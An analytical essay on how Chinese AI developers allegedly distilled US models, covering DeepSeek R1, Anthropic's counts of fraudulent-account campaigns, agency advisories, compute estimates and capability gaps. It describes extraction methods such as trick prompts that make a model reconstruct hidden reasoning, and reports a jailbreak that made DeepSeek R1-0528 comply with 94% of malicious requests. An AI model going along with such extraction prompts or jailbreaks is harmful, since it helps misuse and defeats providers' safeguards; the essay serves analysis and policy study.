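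The evidence is weaker for the original R1. It consists of Microsoft's reported observations from autumn 2024, OpenAI's testimony to the House committee, and the agencies' statement that the campaign began by late 2024. These accounts may overlap heavily, since Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, the committee relied on OpenAI, and the agencies may have relied on both companies. Deliberate collection of OpenAI's outputs still seems more likely than not, because the three accounts agree on the timing and collecting the outputs was cheap, easy and useful. DeepSeek's denial also does not rule out several kinds of deliberate collection.

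OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, so anyone who opened an account for that purpose broke the agreement. Someone who downloaded web pages where other people had posted ChatGPT's answers had made no such agreement. Whether DeepSeek broke the terms therefore depends almost entirely on whether it collected the outputs from OpenAI, either directly or through others. Toner calls the breach a contractual violation, which is much narrower than the House committee's "unlawful" and "stealing". Toner adds that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

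### What DeepSeek could have copied from o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model that December. o1 was the obvious model for DeepSeek to imitate, but OpenAI hid its reasoning traces, which included false starts, checks and corrections. Customers received the final answer, usually with a short worked explanation, and ChatGPT also displayed a summary of the reasoning.

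A developer can use o1's final answers as an answer key for problems that lack one, then run reinforcement learning against that key. The short explanations can serve as fine-tuning examples, and o1 could also have graded attempts by DeepSeek's own models. None of this would have directly taught a model to reason for thousands of tokens, because customers never received an example of such reasoning.

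A customer could also try to extract the reasoning with trick prompts. The September advisory describes prompts that ask a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, and SecureWorld reports that the agencies single out DeepSeek for extracting step-by-step reasoning this way. The model's response is a new explanation, not the hidden trace. For example, a model that has just answered "12" to a mathematics problem can write a tidy derivation that ends in 12 and leave out the two approaches that failed along the way. Such explanations are still useful for training, as textbook solutions are.

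When OpenAI testified that DeepSeek had extracted "reasoning outputs", it could have meant these reconstructions, ordinary step-by-step answers from GPT-4o, or leaked raw traces from o1. Only the leaked traces would offer a serious alternative to DeepSeek's own account of R1. Determining which of the three it was would require OpenAI's logs.

### Where R1's reasoning came from

R1-Zero is the best evidence of where R1's ability came from. It learned without example solutions and still scored within two points of the finished R1 on AIME 2024. So even if OpenAI's models wrote every example that DeepSeek used to make R1 readable, those examples could account for at most a small part of R1's ability in mathematics. They could account for more of its readability and its skill at general writing, where R1-Zero was poor.

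Text from OpenAI's models could still have helped R1-Zero through its base model. DeepSeek says the training data for V3-Base ends in July 2024, two months before the public could use any version of o1, so the text must have come from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were weak at competition mathematics. Thousands of GPT-4's step-by-step solutions on the web may well have made V3-Base a better starting point for reinforcement learning. But every developer who trained on the web in 2024 had that advantage, so it cannot explain why DeepSeek in particular produced R1.

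This argument depends on DeepSeek having described its training honestly. DeepSeek published the weights of R1-Zero and R1 but not the training data, so nobody can rule out that the data included text from OpenAI's models. But other developers have shown that the method works, including Microsoft AI, which tried to keep AI-written text out of its pretraining data. Their results don't prove that DeepSeek did the same, but they do mean that R1's performance is not itself a sign of copying.

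Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that engineering alone did not produce the efficiency that made R1 famous. That may be right for DeepSeek's models as a whole, especially the later ones, and OpenAI's outputs may have saved DeepSeek time on general skills, grading and data cleaning. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers can follow so closely. The public evidence suggests that the original R1's reasoning came from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning on a strong base model.

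## How large are the campaigns reported since then?

OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek contained hardly any numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic published counts of requests that three Chinese companies had allegedly sent to its Claude models, and by September the numbers had grown more than tenfold. These counts are the best public evidence of scale, although a request to Claude is not the same as a training example.

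### The first counts

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is presumably one request and its reply. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model uses tools for a long programming task, and on coordinating those tools. Moonshot wanted similar skills, along with data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek collected reasoning on many kinds of task and had Claude grade answers, because such grades can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. It also asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about topics such as dissidents and party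 leaders.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic used the metadata to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence about MiniMax is the most persuasive, because Anthropic noticed that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and could compare the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Anthropic has not published its logs. The companies also bought access through resellers that serve many customers, so the counts depend on Anthropic's judgement about which requests came from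 which company.

Google had reported a much smaller campaign eleven days earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives a size for only one campaign, which used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name anyone responsible, but it attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers all over the world, so the practice is probably not confined to China.

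### The counts from June and September

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. In a letter sent to two US senators on 10 June and obtained by Reuters, Anthropic said it had counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

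Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five. The table compares these with the February figures. All the counts are lower bounds, and each daily average is the count divided by the length of its period.

| Company | February count | September count | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
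| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none | | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if the September count includes all 28.8 million exchanges reported in the letter, it includes about 122 million more. If Alibaba made all of these between 6 June and the end of July, it averaged about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covered. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after Anthropic wrote to the senators,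 or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

In February, Interconnects argued that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and were probably the work of a small team. That was reasonable at the time, but the new count of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks is hard to explain as a small experiment.

But not all of these exchanges produced training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as their own models' output. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of such exchanges. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its research software, which may have been valuable but is not distillation.

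The counts also exclude some of the text that companies acquired. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and these would not appear in a count of SenseTime's own requests.

Nobody outside Anthropic has checked any of these figures. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on AI chips and argues that distillation undermines them. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a summary of an October 2026 report by a Washington think tank, therefore labels the counts as allegations by the provider. Its headline total of 44.8 million exchanges combines only the February and June disclosures, so it was out of date when it appeared.

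### How much text, and at what price?

To compare these campaigns with known training sets, one has to convert exchanges into tokens, and Anthropic gives no token counts. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the 16.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

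This estimate combines Anthropic's count of exchanges with an informed guess at the number of tokens in each. By this estimate, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 38 to 95 times as much text as the roughly 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to train its six small students. They collected 8 to 21 times as much as the fine-tuning set for the open Olmo 3 models, which had 20 billion tokens. According to Interconnects, a set ten times the size of Olmo 3's is quite reasonable, and this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

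The estimate may be far too high for agentic work, because an agent's software typically sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If a programming task takes 50 exchanges and each adds 500 tokens, the last exchange contains 25,000 tokens and the average is 12,750, which is within the assumed range. The 50 exchanges total 637,500 tokens, but only 25,000 are distinct. If every task were like this, 16.4 million exchanges would contain 8.2 billion tokens of distinct text, including any bad answers the developers later threw away. That is about twice DeepSeek's set and less than half of Olmo 3's.

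The price varies just as widely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists current prices of $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million the model writes. If Claude had written every token in the higher estimates, the bill would be between $6.6 million and $16.4 million. In the example with repeated text, most of the tokens would qualify for the discounted rate of $0.20 per million for recently processed text. With the repeated text at that rate and all the new text at $40 per million, the total would be about $370,000.

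These figures are what the same amount of text would cost today from Anthropic's best public model. The companies used older models, and SecureWorld reports that resellers charge a fraction of the official price. Anthropic says some of the resellers' accounts ran on stolen credit cards, so the cardholders may have paid part of the bill. Even $16.4 million is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading system from scratch.

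For the 190 million exchanges in the September report, the same two methods give estimates ranging from 95 billion tokens of distinct text to 4.7 trillion tokens in total. At list prices, these would cost about $4 million and $190 million. Even the 95 billion tokens would be nearly five times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

### What the US agencies say about the other five companies

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, numbered AA26-251A, names five companies besides DeepSeek. It is less specific about volume than Anthropic's reports, giving only broad figures of billions of tokens and millions of exchanges, but it covers more American models. The table combines the accounts in SecureWorld and The Next Web.

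| Company | Models it allegedly used | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, from mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 and other GPT, Claude and Gemini models | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba, late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen: customer service and agentic tasks |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet and Opus, and Gemini | M2: reasoning traces and data for reinforcement learning |
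| StepFun, late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, and several versions of GPT-5 | Step 4: coding and agentic tasks |
| Z.AI, by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The advisory partly repeats what Anthropic had already published. For example, the agencies report that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, but this detail comes from Anthropic's February post, so it is not independent confirmation. Only the agencies accuse StepFun, and only Anthropic accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies also date Alibaba's campaign to late 2025, before the much larger one that Anthropic describes. The agencies may have had other sources or finished collecting information earlier.

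The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. Awareness is plausible, since Beijing openly promotes distillation as a way to spread AI through Chinese industry. But Reuters reviewed Chinese government documents and found no instructions for companies to distil American models.

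The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", as CyberScoop quotes them. Counts of exchanges cannot establish this, because they measure how much text a company obtained, not how much its models improved.

### Did Claude Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

The most disputed claim in the advisory is that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The White House had already made a similar accusation in July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* notes that Moonshot presented K3 as equal to leading Western models such as Fable 5, and that accusations of distillation followed immediately.

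The dates leave Moonshot little time to have distilled Fable 5. Anthropic announced the model on 9 June, according to TensorFeed's *Claude Fable 5*. Freifeld reports that the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, fearing that Chinese military intelligence might use it, and that Anthropic responded by disabling access worldwide. In a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), senators write that the restrictions were fully lifted on 30 June. Moonshot released K3 in July, and by 22 July the press was reporting the accusations. Moonshot therefore had about three days with Fable 5 before the shutdown and at most about three weeks after 30 June, plus any time when access had been partly restored.

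Lambert concludes from the timeline that Fable 5, as a teacher, probably had no effect on K3, because a model at K3's level needs a lot of further training after learning from a teacher's answers.

Anthropic's September report also gives the agencies little support. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up and switched to other models. Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, Anthropic's next tier of models. Anthropic holds the logs and has good reason to publicise any copying of its best public model, so its silence about Moonshot and Fable counts against the claim. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from a reseller without Anthropic noticing.

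The agencies and Lambert could both be right if Moonshot added a small amount of Fable's text late in training and it made little difference. Older Claude models are much more plausible teachers for K3, since in February Anthropic had already reported 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot.

### Distillation in published research

Much Chinese use of American models is done openly. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (carried in AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

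In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The paper appeared two months after OpenAI released its preview of o1 and two months before DeepSeek released R1. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

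Alibaba researchers published a more systematic method in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on the results.

These papers are better evidence than the providers' counts that Chinese developers train on American models' text, because the developers themselves describe doing it, but they are weaker evidence of scale. The Shanghai project used about as many examples as one of Alibaba's alleged campaigns collected every few minutes at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query, because a Chinese team can keep an American model's answer to a hard question and train on it as often as it likes.

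## How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation?

A US official told Reuters, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

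Anthropic's view is closer to the official's. In its February post, it says that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it gives no measurement of that share.

### The case for a smaller share

Lambert thinks distillation mainly helps a developer get started in a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A follower could gather physics questions, collect a frontier model's solutions and fine-tune on them. That is only the start of post-training, so Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers scale up reinforcement learning. Earlier, in February, Interconnects stopped short of calling distillation a crucial factor in Chinese laboratories' post-training, but said it can bring massive gains to a laboratory without its own training pipeline.

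Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and expects that ending distillation would not greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. They could still use RLVR without access to Claude or GPT, because the model learns from its own attempts. A teacher's solutions can supply the first successes, but a developer can also sample many answers from its own model, fine-tune on the correct ones and repeat, which takes more computing power. R1-Zero and Microsoft's model show that a developer can start without a teacher's reasoning traces, though Millidge doubts that Microsoft removed all such traces from its data.

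Millidge also argues that Chinese developers could replace the teacher model with human experts. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for experts' worked solutions, and China has plenty of experts. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, reports that China has no comparable data industry and that one team found local vendors' work too poor to use. It still predicts that ending distillation would cause only a temporary setback, because new data vendors can easily enter the market. It also argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need distillation most, since Alibaba and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. Independent companies may need it more, but Anthropic has since attributed the largest distillation campaign it has reported, by far, to Alibaba.

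Millidge's and Lambert's argument is weakest where it assumes that a model gains little from a teacher during reinforcement learning. The model must make its own attempts, but another model can write the tasks and grade the results. Anthropic's February post says that some of the extraction was meant to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Millidge names the diversity and robustness of training environments as one of the real bottlenecks, and a stronger model could help improve both. Lambert replies that using models as graders is messy and that the strongest ones cost too much for this. That is a reasonable objection to having a model grade every attempt, but a developer pays for a task only once and can reuse it.

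### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay is the most explicit attempt to quantify distillation's contribution. Epoch notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, then considers whether a follower could make up a tenfold disadvantage by using its compute more efficiently.

A follower could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI doubts that the first two close the gap. The leaders have more compute for experiments and pay more for researchers, and they can copy published Chinese methods just as easily. Distillation, by contrast, helps the follower more than the leader.

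To estimate the saving, Epoch AI first looks at the Qwen students that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. They performed as well as ordinary models with several times more pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. One reason for the large difference may be that scores convert into compute differently on each test. Suppose that ten times more pretraining compute raises the score on one test by 5 points and on another by 20. A student that gains 10 points on both tests has then saved a factor of 100 on the first and about 3 on the second.

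The comparison also credits distillation with gains that a model can get by learning to reason without a teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32B model this way, using reinforcement learning alone. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's scores in the s1 experiment as the baseline, the DeepSeek model's gain was about three-quarters of distillation's on MATH-500 and a little under half on GPQA Diamond. The test conditions differed, so these fractions are rough, but much of the apparent saving on mathematics evidently doesn't require a teacher. The essay's comparison of pretraining leaves out the compute that the reinforcement learning requires.

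DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on R1's written answers. Epoch AI mistakenly states in a footnote that they learned from R1's full token probabilities. A customer of a closed model could also train on its answers, though not on its hidden reasoning, so this evidence is more relevant to followers than Epoch AI suggests.

For broader abilities, Epoch AI looks at Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also improved other parts of the process, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution in that case. For models of equal size, a sixth of the tokens means about a sixth of the pretraining compute. But the token count leaves out the compute the Olmo team used to generate synthetic data, which Interconnects puts at millions of GPU hours. That is a large amount,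 since DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million GPU hours, though on different hardware. When a follower buys answers from a closed model, the provider's computers do this work, which is why Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute.

The last comparison is with OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI distilled from its larger ones. Judging by their speed, they may be several times smaller. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but voters often miss differences in ability, as they did with the imitation models of 2023. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 and GPT-5 mini 144.2. According to Epoch AI's analysis, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so GPT-5 mini is about five months behind. OpenAI could train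 it on full token probabilities and hidden reasoning, which an outsider could not obtain.

From this evidence, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation saves a follower several times the compute for broad abilities, but less than ten times. A several-fold saving is plausible for training a single model, but it doesn't translate directly into the tenfold gap, which concerns whole companies' spending. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If final runs took a fifth of a company's compute, cutting their compute sixfold would free only a sixth of the total. The company would save more if distillation also spared it some experiments, but nobody has estimated how much.

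R1 is hard to explain if most of the followers' progress comes from distillation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. R1 scored only about three points lower than o1 on the ECI. If R1's reasoning came mainly from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, as seems likely, DeepSeek saved compute more through good engineering and knowing that OpenAI had already made reasoning models work than through distillation. The figure for o1 is speculative, but knowing which idea works may sometimes help a follower as much as training on another model's outputs.

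### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually express the gap as the time since the leading models were as good as the follower's current one. To compare models that took different tests, they use item response theory, a method from exam scoring. In the version used by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, model *i* solves task *j* with probability

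p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j the task's difficulty. Fitting this to many results gives each model one ability score, which CAISI then rescales so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. The odds therefore differ by a factor of about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

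CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that newer Chinese model, released in June, as similar to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July too, and the commentator scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI for it from the first results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The most recent figures are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and cover particular skills.

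| Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 on the ECI, July 2026 (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
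| Open-weight models on furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 |
| Open-weight models on cyber skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 |

Many Chinese models are open-weight, but some of Alibaba's best models are closed, and several American companies publish weights. The choice of test also matters. Agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 did especially well on those.

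Measuring the lag in months can also hide a widening gap in capability. The four-month lag Epoch AI found corresponded to an average difference of 8 ECI points, which would take the frontier about seven months to gain at its usual pace. If a leader releases a much better model today, the difference in points grows immediately, but the lag in months doesn't, because it is counted from the date the leaders passed the follower's level.

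It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by four months in early 2026, up from three in its previous measurement. Their lag in cyber skills has shrunk. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that lag at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and four to seven more recently. The official who credited distillation with narrowing the gap may have meant the gap in particular skills, or that Chinese models had kept up despite export controls.

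### Why the lag does not reveal the effect

Measuring the lag more accurately would not show how much distillation contributes. The observed gap equals the gap there would have been without distillation minus the effect of distillation, and only the observed gap is known. A follower that is 8 points behind might have been 9 points behind without distillation, or 18. At the usual pace, distillation's effect would be one point, or under a month of progress, in the first case and ten points, or nearly nine months, in the second.

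Comparing changes over time has the same problem. The campaigns that Anthropic reported grew more than tenfold between February and September, and no measure of the lag changed nearly as much. Distillation may have had little effect, or it may have offset the leaders' growing advantage in computing power. New text also takes months to reach a finished model. And a leading company can shorten the measured lag by keeping its best model private, which scaling01 thinks has happened.

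scaling01 tried to detect distillation in the rate of progress, and found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate. Followers may progress faster because the leaders have shown them what to aim for, or because they train for the skills the index measures. The Chinese models were also not catching up on the ECI, as they should have been if distillation had raised their general ability much faster than that of the leaders.

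### Where the scores fall short

Followers' weak results on some tests are another kind of evidence. V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then roughly two months old, in DeepSeek's own results, but level with GPT-5, then eight months old, in CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick ones that made V4 look bad. When CAISI ran a non-public version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

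CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 allows a wider comparison. The scores below are percentages. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI keeps the tasks private.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
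| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | not given | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 in mathematics and science but did much worse on PortBench, even though its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. *How far behind are open models* finds the same tendency across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Whether a test is private can't fully explain the gap, because GLM-5.2 also did badly on both hacking tests in the table, which are public. Z.ai published no cyber results of its own, so the scores may depend partly on which tests a developer prepares for.

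The followers show a similar weakness on long tasks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described its performance on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable public American models finished six and seven times. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

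There is less evidence about factual recall. Epoch AI says OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, but these are small models distilled by their owner. GLM-5.2's result on GPQA Diamond shows no obvious lack of scientific knowledge, though the test is multiple-choice and also rewards reasoning. A better test would be to ask the large Chinese models for obscure facts without giving them answer choices.

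### Distillation, size or preparation for the tests?

Distillation could produce this pattern, since student models learn best what the teacher's text covers and buyers ask for help with popular tasks. scaling01 proposes a more specific test: a follower that relies on American companies' outputs should be unusually weak in hacking and biological weapons, because those companies block many questions on these subjects. Evaluators turn off some of those safeguards when they test American models, but a distiller has to deal with them.

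The results so far are mixed. According to scaling01, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's network attack tests, although it rivalled Opus 4.8 on many of the coding tests Z.ai reported. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models are further behind in cyber than overall. But CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February, while its overall ability matched that of a model from December. That suggests it was less far behind in cyber than overall. Its poor result on PortBench doesn't fit the theory well either, since providers have no reason to block requests to translate ordinary programs.

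Model size explains only some of the differences. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as GLM-5.2, and did better on both cyber tests. DeepSeek V4 is about twice the size of GLM-5.2 but did no better overall. The sizes of the leading American models are not public, so a proper comparison with them isn't possible. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that Kimi K3 is further behind in pretraining than in post-training. If so, the shortfall on unfamiliar tasks may come mostly from a weaker base model.

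Preparation for benchmarks has the most direct support. Interconnects says that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks differently, which makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. The contrast between V4's results on the tests DeepSeek chose and its results on CAISI's tests is consistent with this. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cyber skills or the handling of very long texts. A developer can get such results without cheating, because reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble a benchmark will raise the score on it more than it raises general ability.

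These explanations overlap, because a company can use a teacher's answers to prepare for a benchmark and may do so because it can't afford a larger base model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributed all the gains of GLM-5.3 to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments, on the same base model as GLM-5.2. This supports Lambert's view of where progress now comes from, unless a stronger American model generated the environments.

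### Evidence that would separate the causes

A controlled experiment could measure the effect of distillation directly. Developers would fine-tune copies of one strong base model on solutions from different sources: a closed frontier model, an open-weight model, or the base model's own correct attempts. They would then give every copy the same reinforcement learning and compare the copies on private tests and long tasks. The reinforcement learning is essential because a head start from fine-tuning may disappear during later training. Another copy should use tasks and grades from the frontier model but none of its solutions, to test the kind of help that Lambert and Millidge mostly discount. Published experiments have compared teachers, but usually with small student models and without large-scale reinforcement learning afterwards.

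A cheaper check would be to run PortBench and the simulated network attack on Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which was trained without a teacher model. If it also did much worse on them than its public benchmark results suggest, distillation would be a less likely explanation for the Chinese models' shortfall. If it did not, distillation would be a more likely explanation, though Microsoft's model differs from the Chinese models in other ways.

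An effective cut in access to American models would provide evidence of how much real followers gain from distillation. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 in June provides almost none, because it lasted less than three weeks and left older Claude models available. After a longer and broader cut, researchers could compare companies that had relied heavily on American outputs with companies that had not. If the first group's lag grew from six months to nine while the second group's grew from seven to eight, the extra two months would be a rough estimate of how much distillation had shortened the first group's lag. The second group is needed because other conditions will change at the same time. In November, for example, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. The comparison would miss part of the effect if the companies switched to open-weight teachers,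 although that would show how easily they can replace the closed ones.

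## Do a teacher's safeguards and habits pass to the student?

In its February post, Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, an April White House memo said that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Refusing to help with a weapon and answering political questions honestly are different behaviours, and the evidence on them differs.

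### Why a student might lose safeguards

Some safeguards are in the model's weights, because developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that check what the customer sends and what the model writes, and block dangerous content. A student cannot learn a classifier from the teacher's text, so a follower who wants one has to build it.

A student could learn refusals, since they are text, but followers mostly collect useful answers. Someone who wants a coding assistant sends coding tasks, which the teacher rarely refuses, and filters may remove the few refusals it gives. DeepSeek, for example, kept only correct answers to its reasoning questions. The student therefore sees many helpful answers and very few refusals.

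Answers about weapons that the teacher's safeguards block are missing from the training text, so the student doesn't learn them directly. But skill at ordinary programming also helps with hacking, and the student may use that skill for anyone who asks.

### How Chinese models respond to harmful requests

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

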